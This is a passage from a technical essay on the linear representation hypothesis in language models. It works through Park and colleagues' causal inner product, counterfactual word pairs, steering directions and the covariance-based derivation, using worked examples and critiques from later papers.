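Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it disfavours an A that stretches the token vectors. In an idealised model that penalises the squared lengths of both token and context vectors, the minimum fixes the coordinates up to a rotation or reflection, and so fixes every cosine. But actual weight decay does not penalise the context vectors directly, because the model computes them rather than storing them as weights.

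Normalisation just before the output layer restricts A further. LLaMA models rescale the final internal vector to a standard size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. This rules out a general A, but A can still rescale individual coordinates. For example, dividing the second gain by 3 and multiplying the second coordinate of every token vector by 3 leaves all outputs the same, but lowers the cosine between the token vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) from 0.71 to 0.32.

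Gemma has *tied* matrices, meaning it uses the same table for its token vectors and for the word vectors that enter its first layer, so changing the token vectors by A also changes the network's input. If A carried through the whole network, the context vectors would change by A too, but they must change by A⁻ᵀ to keep the scores the same. A and A⁻ᵀ are equal only when A is a rotation or reflection, which preserves cosines. Tying therefore makes Euclidean angles less arbitrary, but not necessarily more meaningful. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, Euclidean cosines fitted the concepts fairly well in LLaMA-2, which does not tie its matrices, and poorly in Gemma-2B. As possible explanations, they suggest that LLaMA-2's initialisation or some implicit effect of training spreads its token vectors evenly, and that tying gives Gemma's vectors a meaningful origin.

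Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) make a theoretical case for the dot product in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They model each token as a list of yes-or-no concepts and each text as determining the values of some of them. Learning a concept then involves an implicit two-way classification problem, on which gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. They prove that, with fixed context vectors and a simplified loss, all token differences for the same concept come to point the same way. They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the plain dot product, which would explain why Euclidean geometry sometimes works. The proof about parallel differences replaces the deep network with a look-up table of vectors and covers only part of the full training problem.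 The margin is also a Euclidean distance, so the direction gradient descent converges to depends on the coordinates in which training takes place.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a given set of weights is a fact about those weights. They argue that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry stays the same across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. Such evidence would show that a particular training recipe reproducibly yields certain Euclidean cosines, but not that the cosines follow from the function the model computes or that another recipe would produce the same angles. A right angle also would not show that the model can vary two concepts independently. In the four-word example, some vector changes the sex of the next word without changing its language as long as the two directions are not parallel, whether they are at 45 degrees or at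 90.

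## Collecting the word pairs that define a concept

A list of word pairs can identify a concept direction before anyone has chosen an inner product, because whether two differences between token vectors are parallel doesn't depend on the coordinates. Park and colleagues start by informally defining a concept as any factor of variation that someone can change in isolation. For example, translating "king" as "roi" changes the language but not the monarch's sex.

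### A concept as a cause of the next word

Formally, a concept is an unobserved variable W. The context X influences W, and W influences the output word Y. For example, after "Long live the", the context makes a male or a female monarch more likely, and the monarch's sex helps determine whether the next word is "king" or "queen". Park and colleagues took this set-up from work by Wang and others on diffusion models.

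*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* restricts each concept variable W to two values, 0 and 1, and fixes an order between them, as in male ⇒ female. Reversing the order reverses the sign of the concept's direction. Concepts with more than two values, such as kinds of animal, need an extension of the theory.

Each concept variable W has two *counterfactual outputs*. Y(0) is the output word when W is 0, and Y(1) is the output word when W is 1 and everything else stays the same. For male ⇒ female, the pair (Y(0), Y(1)) is a random draw from a set containing pairs such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). Park and colleagues also assume that the output word determines the concept's value, so "king" always means W = 0. Under this assumption, the set of pairs fully specifies the concept, and researchers can work from lists of words without finding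 W inside the model or intervening on it. The causal language describes an idealised account of how a word is produced.

### Four words for two concepts

Two concepts W and Z are *causally separable* if the output Y(W = w, Z = z) is well defined for all four combinations of values. Language and sex pass, because each combination has a word:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| male | king | roi |
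| female | queen | reine |

The concepts English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not causally separable, because only one of the four combinations of their values is possible. If both are 0, the word is English. If both are 1, the word would have to be French and Russian at once. If one is 0 and the other is 1, the word would have to be English and also either French or Russian.

Separable concepts can still be correlated in real text. If French texts were disproportionately about men, language and sex would be correlated in the training data, but they would still be separable because French would still have the word "reine" ("queen").

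Under the strict definition, English ⇒ French and German ⇒ Spanish are not separable, even though they have no language in common, because no word is both French and Spanish. Researchers in this area tend to treat such contrasts as separable anyway.

### From pairs to a direction

A vector γ_W is the *unembedding representation* of W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αγ_W, with α > 0

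The multiplier α can vary from pair to pair, so the differences only need to lie on one ray, a half-line starting at zero. Any positive multiple of γ_W also satisfies the definition, which therefore fixes the direction of γ_W but not its length.

Differences in a real model scatter around a ray at best, and how closely they do so is an empirical matter. Park and colleagues estimate the direction by averaging the differences over the n pairs they have:

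γ̃_W = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

They then rescale γ̃_W to length 1 under the causal inner product. This doesn't affect the direction, and neither does the choice of coordinates, because multiplying every token vector by a matrix A also multiplies the average by A. Earlier research on word embeddings found that averaging over pairs gives more consistent directions than using single pairs.

Averaging over more pairs reduces the effect of a faulty one. Suppose every pair has the difference (0, 2) except one faulty pair, which has (2, 0). With four pairs, the average is (0.5, 1.5), which is 18 degrees away from the right direction. With 63 pairs, the error is less than 1 degree. Park and colleagues recompute the average without a given pair when they test whether that pair agrees with its concept's direction, since otherwise the pair would be partly compared with itself.

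### The 27 lists

Park and colleagues collected pairs for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Their lists contain 641 pairs in all, between 4 and 63 for each concept.

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Example pair | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | 6 | accept, accepts | 27–47 |
| Prefixes and suffixes | 6 | begin, beginner | 5–18 |
| Plurals, possessives, comparatives and superlatives | 4 | album, albums | 4–63 |
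| Size, colour, part, capital city and sex | 5 | actor, actress | 11–21 |
| Lower case to upper case | 1 | always, Always | 34 |
| Frequent to infrequent | 1 | bad, terrible | 32 |
| Languages | 4 | April, avril | 22–46 |

The first 22 concepts come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of related word pairs built for the word-analogy test. The language concepts are English ⇒ French, French ⇒ German, French ⇒ Spanish and German ⇒ Spanish. The last concept, frequent ⇒ infrequent, pairs common words with rarer synonyms.

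Some of the pairs for the 22 BATS concepts came from other sources. Park and colleagues took the capital cities from a public spreadsheet and had GPT-4 write the pairs for size, possessive pronouns and capitalisation. GPT-4 also wrote the synonyms and all the translations, bringing its total to 228 of the 641 pairs. Park and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary, word2word, to find Wikipedia passages in each language on which to test the directions.

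Later researchers collected the pairs differently. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied all 28 pairings of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took English, German, French and Spanish translations from word2word and used Google Translate for Dutch, Swedish, Portuguese and Italian.

Park, Nief and colleagues instead gave the model openings that a verb usually follows, such as "I don't want to", and collected the likely next tokens. Anthropic's Claude then identified the base form of each verb and supplied the words to pair with it. This gave over 300 pairs for three verb concepts and English ⇒ French, compared with 156 in the 2023 lists for the same four concepts. The researchers used the pairs to search 10,000 web texts for places where the model's three most likely next tokens all belonged to the same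 side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. These places gave them two groups of context vectors from ordinary text, so nobody had to write contrasting sentences.

### Where the pairs go wrong

LLaMA-2 splits many words into several tokens. "Princess" becomes "prin" and "cess", so there is no vector γ(princess). Park and colleagues drop every pair that contains such a word, including "prince" and "princess", which partly explains why some lists are short. Male ⇒ female has 11 pairs, and five concepts have fewer than 10, including pronoun ⇒ possessive with 4 and the prefix "un-" with 5. With so few pairs, a single bad one can change a concept's direction a lot. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which reuses the 27 concepts to evaluate a different method, has 50 pairs for each of the first two verb concepts, compared with 32 and 31 in the LLaMA-2 lists.

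The opposite problem, a token that is a whole word in one place and a fragment in another, is harder to handle. Park and colleagues cite the French word "est", meaning "east", which is also the first token of "estuary", "estrange" and "estrogen". "Bas" similarly begins "basalt", "baseline" and "basilica". Every text that a token follows in training shapes its vector, so γ(est) reflects English contexts for words like "estuary" as well as French contexts for "east". Removing all such words isn't feasible, and Park and colleagues say they add a lot of noise. Marinov and colleagues also had both problems with the three newer models.

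Some pairs differ in more than one way. "April" and "avril" differ in capitalisation as well as language. "Arbeit" and "trabajo", from the German ⇒ Spanish list, also differ in capitalisation and grammatical gender. "Bus" and "seats", an example of thing ⇒ part, also go from singular to plural. Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps any that the pairs share. German capitalises all its nouns, so a direction estimated from German nouns and their translations will include some capitalisation however many pairs there are. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that their capitalisation direction overlaps with every language direction except French ⇒ Spanish, the only one whose two languages have similar capitalisation rules.

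A pair can also be an example of several concepts. Nguyen and Leng's *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that "king" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and playing-card rank. If they were a counterfactual pair for both sex and card rank, their difference would have to lie on both rays, and the two concepts would have the same direction. The definition avoids this only because a counterfactual pair must differ in a single concept, and "king" and "queen" do so only in some contexts. Of the 15 prompts that Park and colleagues generated with GPT-4 to test steering from "king" to "queen", one is about a deck of cards, where the words also differ in rank.

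This objection applies less to the average than to the definition. "Actor" and "actress" are not playing cards, so adding pairs like this one dilutes the card-rank part of the king–queen difference. With 11 pairs, that part is still a noticeable share of the average.

Marinov and colleagues call their translation pairs a practical proxy for ideal interventions. They argue that accidents of vocabulary can't fully explain results that are consistent across many language pairs and three models. This argument is only partly convincing, because they drew the pairs for all three models from the same translations, and a flaw in those translations would affect all three.

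### Concepts that no pair of tokens can show

Some concepts have no single-token pairs. Nguyen and Leng give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token in it makes it false. The pair "true" and "false" would not capture truthfulness either, because their difference tracks which of the two words the model is about to output, and either word can appear in a true or a false statement. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, also depends on the whole answer and how it relates to what the user believes.

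This limit follows from the assumption that the output word determines the concept's value. Park and colleagues define a concept by its output words, but they also define pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must give the same probabilities for every separable concept, and Park and colleagues say that such pairs are difficult to find in practice.

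### Estimating a direction from pairs of prompts

Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a unit vector in an assumed "canonical" space, which a matrix Ψ connects to the model's internal vectors. They don't use the variable W or causal separability, and they replace the word pairs with pairs of prompts, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. For each pair they subtract one internal vector from the other to get differences d₁, …, d_k. The vectors they subtract are context vectors, or their counterparts in earlier layers, so the result corresponds to the steering direction λ_W and not to γ_W.

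To estimate the concept, they transform each difference by Ψ and scale it to length 1, which gives uᵢ = Ψdᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖. They assume that the uᵢ scatter around the concept vector μ according to the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. Its density at u is proportional to exp(κμᵀu), where a larger κ means less scatter. The logarithm of the probability of all the data is then

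κμᵀ(u₁ + … + u_k) + a term that does not depend on μ

This is largest when μ points the same way as the sum of the uᵢ, so that is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Transforming back by Ψ⁻¹ gives a direction in the model's own space:

λ_W ∝ d₁/‖Ψd₁‖ + … + d_k/‖Ψd_k‖

The plain average does not divide each difference by its length, so a few long differences can dominate it. For the differences (0, 1) and (3, 0), the plain average points along (3, 1), while the normalised sum with Ψ as the identity points along (1, 1).

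But length depends on the coordinates, so the normalised sum does too, unless Ψ changes with them. Nguyen and Leng also try Ψ = Σ^½, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. At the last layer, ‖Σ^½d‖ measures how much the change in score varies across tokens when d is added to a context vector. This variation is the same in every coordinate system. At earlier layers, where they also use Σ^½, ‖Σ^½d‖ doesn't have this meaning.

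Nguyen and Leng estimated a direction for truthfulness from six questions with true and false answers, and one for utility from up to 1,000 pairs of scenarios, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2. The plain average and the two normalised sums gave very similar directions, especially from the middle layers onwards, but principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which the data vary most, gave a different one. Nguyen and Leng attribute the agreement between the two normalised sums to LLaMA-2's fairly evenly spread token vectors, which make both denominators grow in about the same proportion. The two sums might agree less in a model whose token vectors are less evenly spread.

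Nguyen and Leng then used the truthfulness direction to choose between answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2, the maximum-likelihood direction got 62.3 per cent right and the PCA direction got 60.7. The models got 32.3 or 47.2 per cent when asked directly, depending on the scoring method. On the other question-answering benchmarks, the maximum-likelihood direction beat PCA by 0.1 to 9 points, though the largest margin shrinks to about 5 points against Nguyen and Leng's own rerun of PCA. None of these tests includes the plain average, so they are evidence for using average differences rather than PCA, but not for the statistical model.

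For steering, Nguyen and Leng used the word lists from 2023. They fed LLaMA-2-7B each word followed by a space and took the internal vector at the space. Adding their directions for male ⇒ female and lower ⇒ upper at the last layer shifted the odds of "queen" and "King" against "king" as intended, and adding French ⇒ Spanish left both almost unchanged. The PCA directions for the first two concepts shifted the odds the wrong way. This may only be a bad choice of sign, since a principal component has no natural one, but the PCA direction for French ⇒ Spanish also pushed towards capital letters, which changing the sign wouldn't fix.

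Prompt pairs extend the method to truthfulness, but these pairs can still differ in several ways. In one of the six truthfulness examples, the true answer is a full sentence about life expectancy in the United States and the false one is "125 years." In another, the true answer is "I have no comment" and the false one is "42." A direction estimated from these examples may partly reflect length or evasiveness. Because the framework drops causal separability, it also doesn't specify which concepts a truthfulness direction should leave unchanged.

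### Who decides that two concepts are separable

Park and colleagues define separability as a property of words. A person who knows English and French can confirm that "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill the four cells without looking at a model. Marinov and colleagues instead compute the causal inner product between two concept directions in a model and take a value near zero as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. If a value near zero were the definition of separability, the claim that separable concepts are orthogonal would be true automatically, and no experiment could test it. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can produce values near zero in a high-dimensional space, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages.

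Park and colleagues ran a check that looks like an independent measurement. For each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, they computed λ_Wᵀγ and λ_Zᵀγ, where λ_W and λ_Z are the steering directions of two concepts. The two numbers were uncorrelated for sex and English ⇒ French, which are separable. They were correlated for the change from a plain verb to its third-person form and the change to its "-ing" form, which are not. However, Park and colleagues had computed the steering directions as λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W, so the covariance between the two numbers is

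λ_WᵀΣλ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z

This is the causal inner product of the two concepts, so the check repeats the orthogonality test in another form and adds no new evidence about separability.

Steering can't show whether two concepts are separable either, because a vector that changes one concept and leaves the other alone exists whenever their directions are not parallel. For example, some vector raises the odds of "accepts" over "accept" without changing the odds of "accepting" over "accept", although no verb form is both third-person and "-ing". So researchers have to judge separability from the language itself, and can then compare that judgement with the model's geometry.

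Judging whether two concepts are separable is not always easy. Pronoun ⇒ possessive applies to words like "he" and country ⇒ capital to words like "Austria", and no set of four words combines them, so it is unclear whether Y(w, z) is well defined for such concepts. Park and colleagues do not list which of the 351 pairs formed by their 27 concepts they consider separable. They explain the larger inner products after computing them, for example by pointing out that several of the concepts are verb forms. Anyone repeating the test could make it stricter by deciding which pairs are separable before computing the inner products.

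## Deriving an inner product from causal separability

A concept's word pairs give its direction γ_W, which works as a probe. Changing the concept takes a different vector, the steering direction λ_W, which Park and colleagues first define without an inner product. They then prove that an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal converts each γ_W into the matching λ_W. They also prove that the covariance of the token vectors gives such an inner product if the vocabulary meets a statistical condition.

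### What counts as a steering direction

The definition starts from pairs of context vectors, λ₀ and λ₁, that meet two conditions:

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀) for every concept Z causally separable from W

Under the first condition, λ₁ makes W = 1 more likely than λ₀ does. Because P(W, Z | λ) = P(W | λ) P(Z | W, λ), the second condition means that P(Z | W, λ) is the same for both vectors. For example, if W is male ⇒ female and Z is English ⇒ French, going from λ₀ to λ₁ can shift probability from words for kings to words for queens, but French words must keep the same share of the probability within each group. The vector λ_W is the *embedding representation* of W, here called its steering direction, if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W for every pair that meets both conditions.

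In slides for a December 2023 workshop, Park and colleagues give two approximate examples. For male ⇒ female, they subtract λ("He is the") from λ("She is the"), and for English ⇒ French, they subtract λ("He is the") from λ("Il est le"). The second example shows why exact pairs are hard to find. "Queen" can follow "He is the", as in "He is the queen's cousin", but "reine" can hardly follow "Il est le", because "le" is the masculine article. Changing the language therefore also changes the odds of a female word relative to a male one, which violates the second condition.

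### Zero on every separable concept

The first result, Lemma 2.4, links the two kinds of direction. For every concept Z that is separable from W,

λ_Wᵀγ_W > 0 and λ_Wᵀγ_Z = 0

To prove it, take a pair λ₀, λ₁ that meets the definition, and four words Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1) that combine the values of W and Z. Suppose the output is one of these four. Fixing W = w then leaves only Y(w,0) and Y(w,1), and Z = 1 means that the word is Y(w,1). The second condition now says that the odds of Y(w,1) against Y(w,0) are the same for λ₀ and λ₁. The first says that the odds of a W = 1 word against its W = 0 counterpart are higher for λ₁. By the log-odds formula, the log-odds of a counterfactual pair equal αλᵀγ_W for some α > 0, so the two conditions become

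α(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ_W > 0 and α′(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ_Z = 0, with α and α′ positive

Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W, the lemma follows.

The restriction to four words matters because, over the whole vocabulary, probability could also move between pairs, say from "king" and "queen" to "actor" and "actress". That could change the overall share of female words even if the odds within every pair stayed the same. The lemma is about odds within pairs, so the probabilities in the definition must also be read as probabilities within pairs.

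The converse holds if there are d − 1 concepts Z₁, …, Z_{d−1}, each separable from W, whose directions together with γ_W form a basis of the d-dimensional space. A vector v with vᵀγ_{Zᵢ} = 0 for every i then satisfies d − 1 independent linear equations, so it lies on a fixed line. If vᵀγ_W > 0 as well, v lies on one half of that line. Any difference λ₁ − λ₀ that meets the definition lies on the same half, so v equals λ_W up to a positive factor.

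In the four-word example, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1), the sex direction is (2, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). The steering directions, up to positive factors, are then (1, −1) for sex and (0, 1) for language. If the language direction were (0, 1), the steering direction for sex would be (1, 0), even with "king" and "queen" in the same places. So γ_W depends only on W's word pairs, but λ_W depends on the directions of all the concepts that steering W must leave unchanged.

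### One inner product for both spaces

A *causal inner product* is an inner product ⟨·,·⟩_C with ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. Like any inner product on a d-dimensional space, it has the form ⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀMv, where the matrix M is symmetric and uᵀMu is positive for every nonzero u.

Theorem 3.2 says that a causal inner product converts γ_W into λ_W. The conversion has a forbidding name, the Riesz isomorphism, but the idea is simple. A context vector λ assigns a number to every token difference u, namely the log-odds λᵀu, and it does so linearly: doubling u doubles the number, and adding two differences adds their numbers. Every linear rule of this sort on a d-dimensional space comes from exactly one λ. Taking the inner product of γ_W with u is also a linear rule for u, so exactly one vector in the context space gives the same numbers. Writing out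 the inner product shows which one:

⟨γ_W, u⟩_C = γ_WᵀMu = (Mγ_W)ᵀu

The conversion maps γ_W to Mγ_W. With the ordinary dot product, M is the identity matrix, so the conversion leaves the entries of γ_W unchanged. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to a context vector is implicitly using the dot product.

Every inner product gives a conversion, and the theorem says that a causal one sends γ_W to the right place. Like the converse of the lemma, it assumes that W has d − 1 separable partners whose directions complete a basis. The proof then takes two lines:

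(Mγ_W)ᵀγ_W = ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩_C > 0

(Mγ_W)ᵀγ_Z = ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C = 0 for every separable Z

These are the two properties in Lemma 2.4. By the lemma's converse, only positive multiples of λ_W have both, so λ_W = Mγ_W up to a positive factor.

The two representations coincide in coordinates where M becomes the identity. Let A be any matrix with AᵀA = M, and replace each token vector γ with Aγ and each context vector λ with A⁻ᵀλ, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The concept's token direction becomes Aγ_W, and its steering direction becomes A⁻ᵀMγ_W = A⁻ᵀAᵀAγ_W = Aγ_W. Park and colleagues mean this when they say that the causal inner product unifies the notions of linear representation.

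### An assumption about the vocabulary

The definition of a causal inner product suggests finding one directly, by collecting many separable concepts and solving for an M that makes their directions orthogonal. For LLaMA-2-7B, this would require 4,096 concepts, each with a well-estimated direction, and Park and colleagues had 27. They call this method infeasible and look for a simpler one that uses the vocabulary.

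Their Assumption 3.3 concerns a token vector γ drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so that each token has the same chance however often it occurs in text. If W and Z are causally separable, the assumption says that λ_Wᵀγ and λ_Zᵀγ are independent. The number λ_Wᵀγ measures how far a token leans towards W = 1. In the four-word example, with λ_W = (1, −1) and λ_Z = (0, 1), it works out like this:

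| Token | Sex score λ_Wᵀγ | Language score λ_Zᵀγ |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0 | 0 |
| queen | 2 | 0 |
| roi | 0 | 1 |
| reine | 2 | 1 |

Knowing one score of a randomly drawn token gives no information about the other. Park and colleagues illustrate this with the example that learning a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They don't claim this independence for words drawn from running text, where separable concepts can be correlated.

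The proof uses only the weaker condition that the two scores are uncorrelated. This condition is easier to believe, but it isn't enough to identify the concept directions. For any covariance matrix Σ of the token vectors, infinitely many sets of d directions satisfy the theorem's equations, so researchers still need word pairs to find the concepts.

### From right angles to the covariance matrix

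Theorem 3.4 assumes that a causal inner product with matrix M exists, that there are d mutually separable concepts W₁, …, W_d whose directions form a basis, and that the uncorrelatedness condition holds. The columns of the matrix G are these directions γᵢ, each scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product.

The entry of GᵀMG in row i and column j is γᵢᵀMγⱼ. This is 1 when i = j, because of the chosen length, and 0 otherwise, because the concepts are separable. Therefore

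GᵀMG = I

The columns of G form a basis, so G has an inverse. Multiplying by G⁻ᵀ on the left and G⁻¹ on the right gives

M = G⁻ᵀG⁻¹, or equivalently M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

This is only the statement that the concepts are orthogonal, in another form. The vocabulary enters through the steering directions, which by Theorem 3.2 are λᵢ = Mγᵢ. For two different concepts, the assumption says that

0 = Cov(λᵢᵀγ, λⱼᵀγ) = λᵢᵀΣλⱼ = γᵢᵀMΣMγⱼ

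The last expression is an off-diagonal entry of GᵀMΣMG, so this matrix is diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the scores λᵢᵀγ across the vocabulary, which are positive as long as the token vectors spread out in all d dimensions. Call the matrix D⁻¹:

GᵀMΣMG = D⁻¹

Because M = G⁻ᵀG⁻¹, the product GᵀM is G⁻¹ and the product MG is G⁻ᵀ. Substituting both gives G⁻¹ΣG⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, and moving G to the other side gives

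Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, or equivalently GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D

If D is the identity matrix, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so M = Σ⁻¹. This gives the formula that Park and colleagues use in all their experiments, ⟨γ, γ′⟩_C = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′.

### The free parameters in D

The theorem does not determine the d positive numbers on the diagonal of D. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, so d entries stay free. For LLaMA-2-7B, that is 8,390,656 entries, 8,386,560 conditions and 4,096 free numbers. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D, and they set D = I.

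The choice has a practical advantage that they do not state explicitly. If D is the identity or a multiple of it, M follows from Σ alone. For any other D, computing M requires G, which contains the 4,096 concept directions, and these are unknown.

Choosing D = I is also less arbitrary than it sounds. If the theorem's assumptions hold, GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D whatever the true D is. Because D is diagonal, γᵢᵀΣ⁻¹γⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j, so Σ⁻¹ makes the d concepts orthogonal even if the true D is not I. The steering directions do not change either, since Σ⁻¹γᵢ is Mγᵢ multiplied by the i-th diagonal entry of D.

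What D does change is the relative length of the separable concepts, and through length it changes the angle between directions that combine several of them. On the four words, every causal inner product has a matrix of the form

M = [[a, −a], [−a, a + b]], with a and b positive

Each of these matrices makes sex and language orthogonal. The step from "king" to "queen" has squared length 4a, and the step from "king" to "roi" has squared length b. The diagonal step from "king" to "reine", (2, 1), changes both concepts. With a = b = 1, its cosine with the sex direction is 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. With a = 1 and b = 4, the cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. Both matrices are causal inner products, but how much of the diagonal step is about sex depends on which one is used.

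In the results on real models, separable concepts should have inner products near zero whatever D is. But the larger values, such as those between two language concepts or two verb forms, come from directions that share components, and their size depends on the choice D = I. I would treat a cosine of 0.4 between two non-separable concepts as a sign that they overlap, but not as a measure of how much.

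### Four words, and then three

For the four words, each counted once, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 5]]

This is the case a = 1, b = 4. Multiplying the sex direction (2, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, −2), a positive multiple of the steering direction (1, −1). The dot product of (2, −2) with the language direction (1, 1) is 2 − 2 = 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal under this inner product. The steps (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have length 2 under it. In coordinates where Σ⁻¹ becomes the identity, the parallelogram is a square, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (0, 2) and "reine" at (2, 2).

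Now suppose that the tokeniser splits "reine" into fragments, as LLaMA-2's splits "princess", and ignore the fragments. The vectors for "king", "queen" and "roi" stay where they were, but the covariance changes:

Σ = [[2/3, 0], [0, 2/9]] and Σ⁻¹ = [[1.5, 0], [0, 4.5]]

The inner product of (2, 0) and (1, 1) is now 3, and both have squared length 6, so their cosine is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The supposed steering direction for sex, Σ⁻¹γ_W, becomes (3, 0). Adding it to a context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6, but also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 3. Adding (1, −1) would still raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "roi" against "king".

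The three-word list violates the assumption about the vocabulary. A French word in the list is always male, so the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, and the cosine is 0.5. The two numbers are linked because, if every token vector is an exact sum of concept steps, the cosine of two concept directions under Σ⁻¹ equals minus the partial correlation of the two concepts across the vocabulary, meaning the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other concepts. In that case, whether two concept directions are at right angles under Σ⁻¹ depends on which combinations of concept values the vocabulary contains, and how often.

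The angle between sex and language shifts even when all four combinations exist, if their numbers are unequal. If a vocabulary has 40 English words for men, 30 English words for women, 25 French words for men and 5 French words for women, and each sits exactly on the matching corner, the cosine is 0.25. A strict reader could object that sex and language stop being separable once no single token means "reine", but no combination is missing in this example.

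Park and colleagues checked the uncorrelatedness condition on LLaMA-2's vocabulary by comparing λ_Wᵀγ with λ_Zᵀγ over all 32,000 tokens. This check cannot test the condition, because they computed the steering directions as Σ⁻¹γ_W, which makes the covariance of the two scores λ_WᵀΣλ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, the causal inner product itself. The identity holds for any two vectors, even random ones. In the three-word list, steering directions computed this way give a correlation of 0.5, identical to the cosine, while the true ones give −0.5. Testing the assumption would require steering directions from another source, such as pairs of prompts.

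### Invariance without causality

The inner product γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′ has the same values in all equivalent coordinates, and the proof needs no assumption about concepts or causes. Replace every token vector γ by Aγ + β. The shift β drops out of the covariance, so Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and a difference u between token vectors becomes Au. Then

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

The proof doesn't single out Σ, though. Give each token y any weight p(y) that does not depend on the coordinates, and compute the covariance with those weights. The result changes to AΣ_pAᵀ in the same way, so its inverse gives another invariant inner product. The weights could be each token's frequency in text, or equal for whole words and zero for fragments. For the four words, different weights give different geometries:

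| Weights for king, queen, roi, reine (%) | Cosine of sex and language | Length of sex step | Length of language step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 33, 33, 33, 0 | 0.50 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 40, 30, 25, 5 | 0.25 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 5, 13, 22, 60 | 0 | 2.26 | 2.59 |

The last row uses the model's own probabilities after the context vector (0.5, 1), but any other context vector would also give a right angle. When the word vectors form an exact parallelogram, each word's score is the sum of a sex part and a language part. Softmax turns this sum into a product, so the two concepts are independent after every text.

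Park, Nief and colleagues adopted this last kind of weighting in 2026. To steer with a probe β_W, they take a small step Δλ that solves Cov[γ | λ]Δλ = εβ_W, where ε is a small number and the covariance weights each token by its probability after the current text. If the covariance were not restricted to one text, this would be the 2023 formula, λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W. They argue that two context vectors should count as close if they produce similar outputs, and for a small step, Cov[γ | λ] measures how much the model's output distribution changes. This justification for the weights does not involve causal separability.

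The two proposals agree when the context vector is zero. Every token then gets the same score and so the same probability, so Σ is exactly Cov[γ | λ = 0]. The 2023 inner product applies to every text the geometry that the 2026 proposal gives to a text after which all 32,000 tokens are equally likely.

Weighting by probability can also leave the equation without a solution. If the model expects only "father" or "uncle", for example, the step from "father" to "mother" lies outside the range of the covariance matrix. Park, Nief and colleagues make the equation solvable by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. But the identity matrix doesn't transform with the token vectors, so the result is no longer exactly invariant.

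Yao and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with stating which inner product they use, because this turns a dispute about the right angles into a precise question about which inner product supports them. Only the assumption about uniformly drawn tokens picks out the inner product built from Σ among the invariant ones.

### How much the premises ask for

The theorems require every token difference of a concept to lie exactly on one ray. Real differences scatter, and Park and colleagues give no bound on how much this weakens the conclusions. In the graph-paper example, moving "reine" from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1) makes the step from "queen" to "reine" (1.2, 1). The steering direction (1, −1) still leaves "roi" against "king" unchanged, but it now changes the log-odds of "reine" against "queen" by 0.2 for every 2 that it adds to "queen" against "king". Moderate scatter of this kind produces moderate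 leakage into the other concept. The theorems do not apply to a concept like thing ⇒ part, which did not appear to have a direction at all in LLaMA-2.

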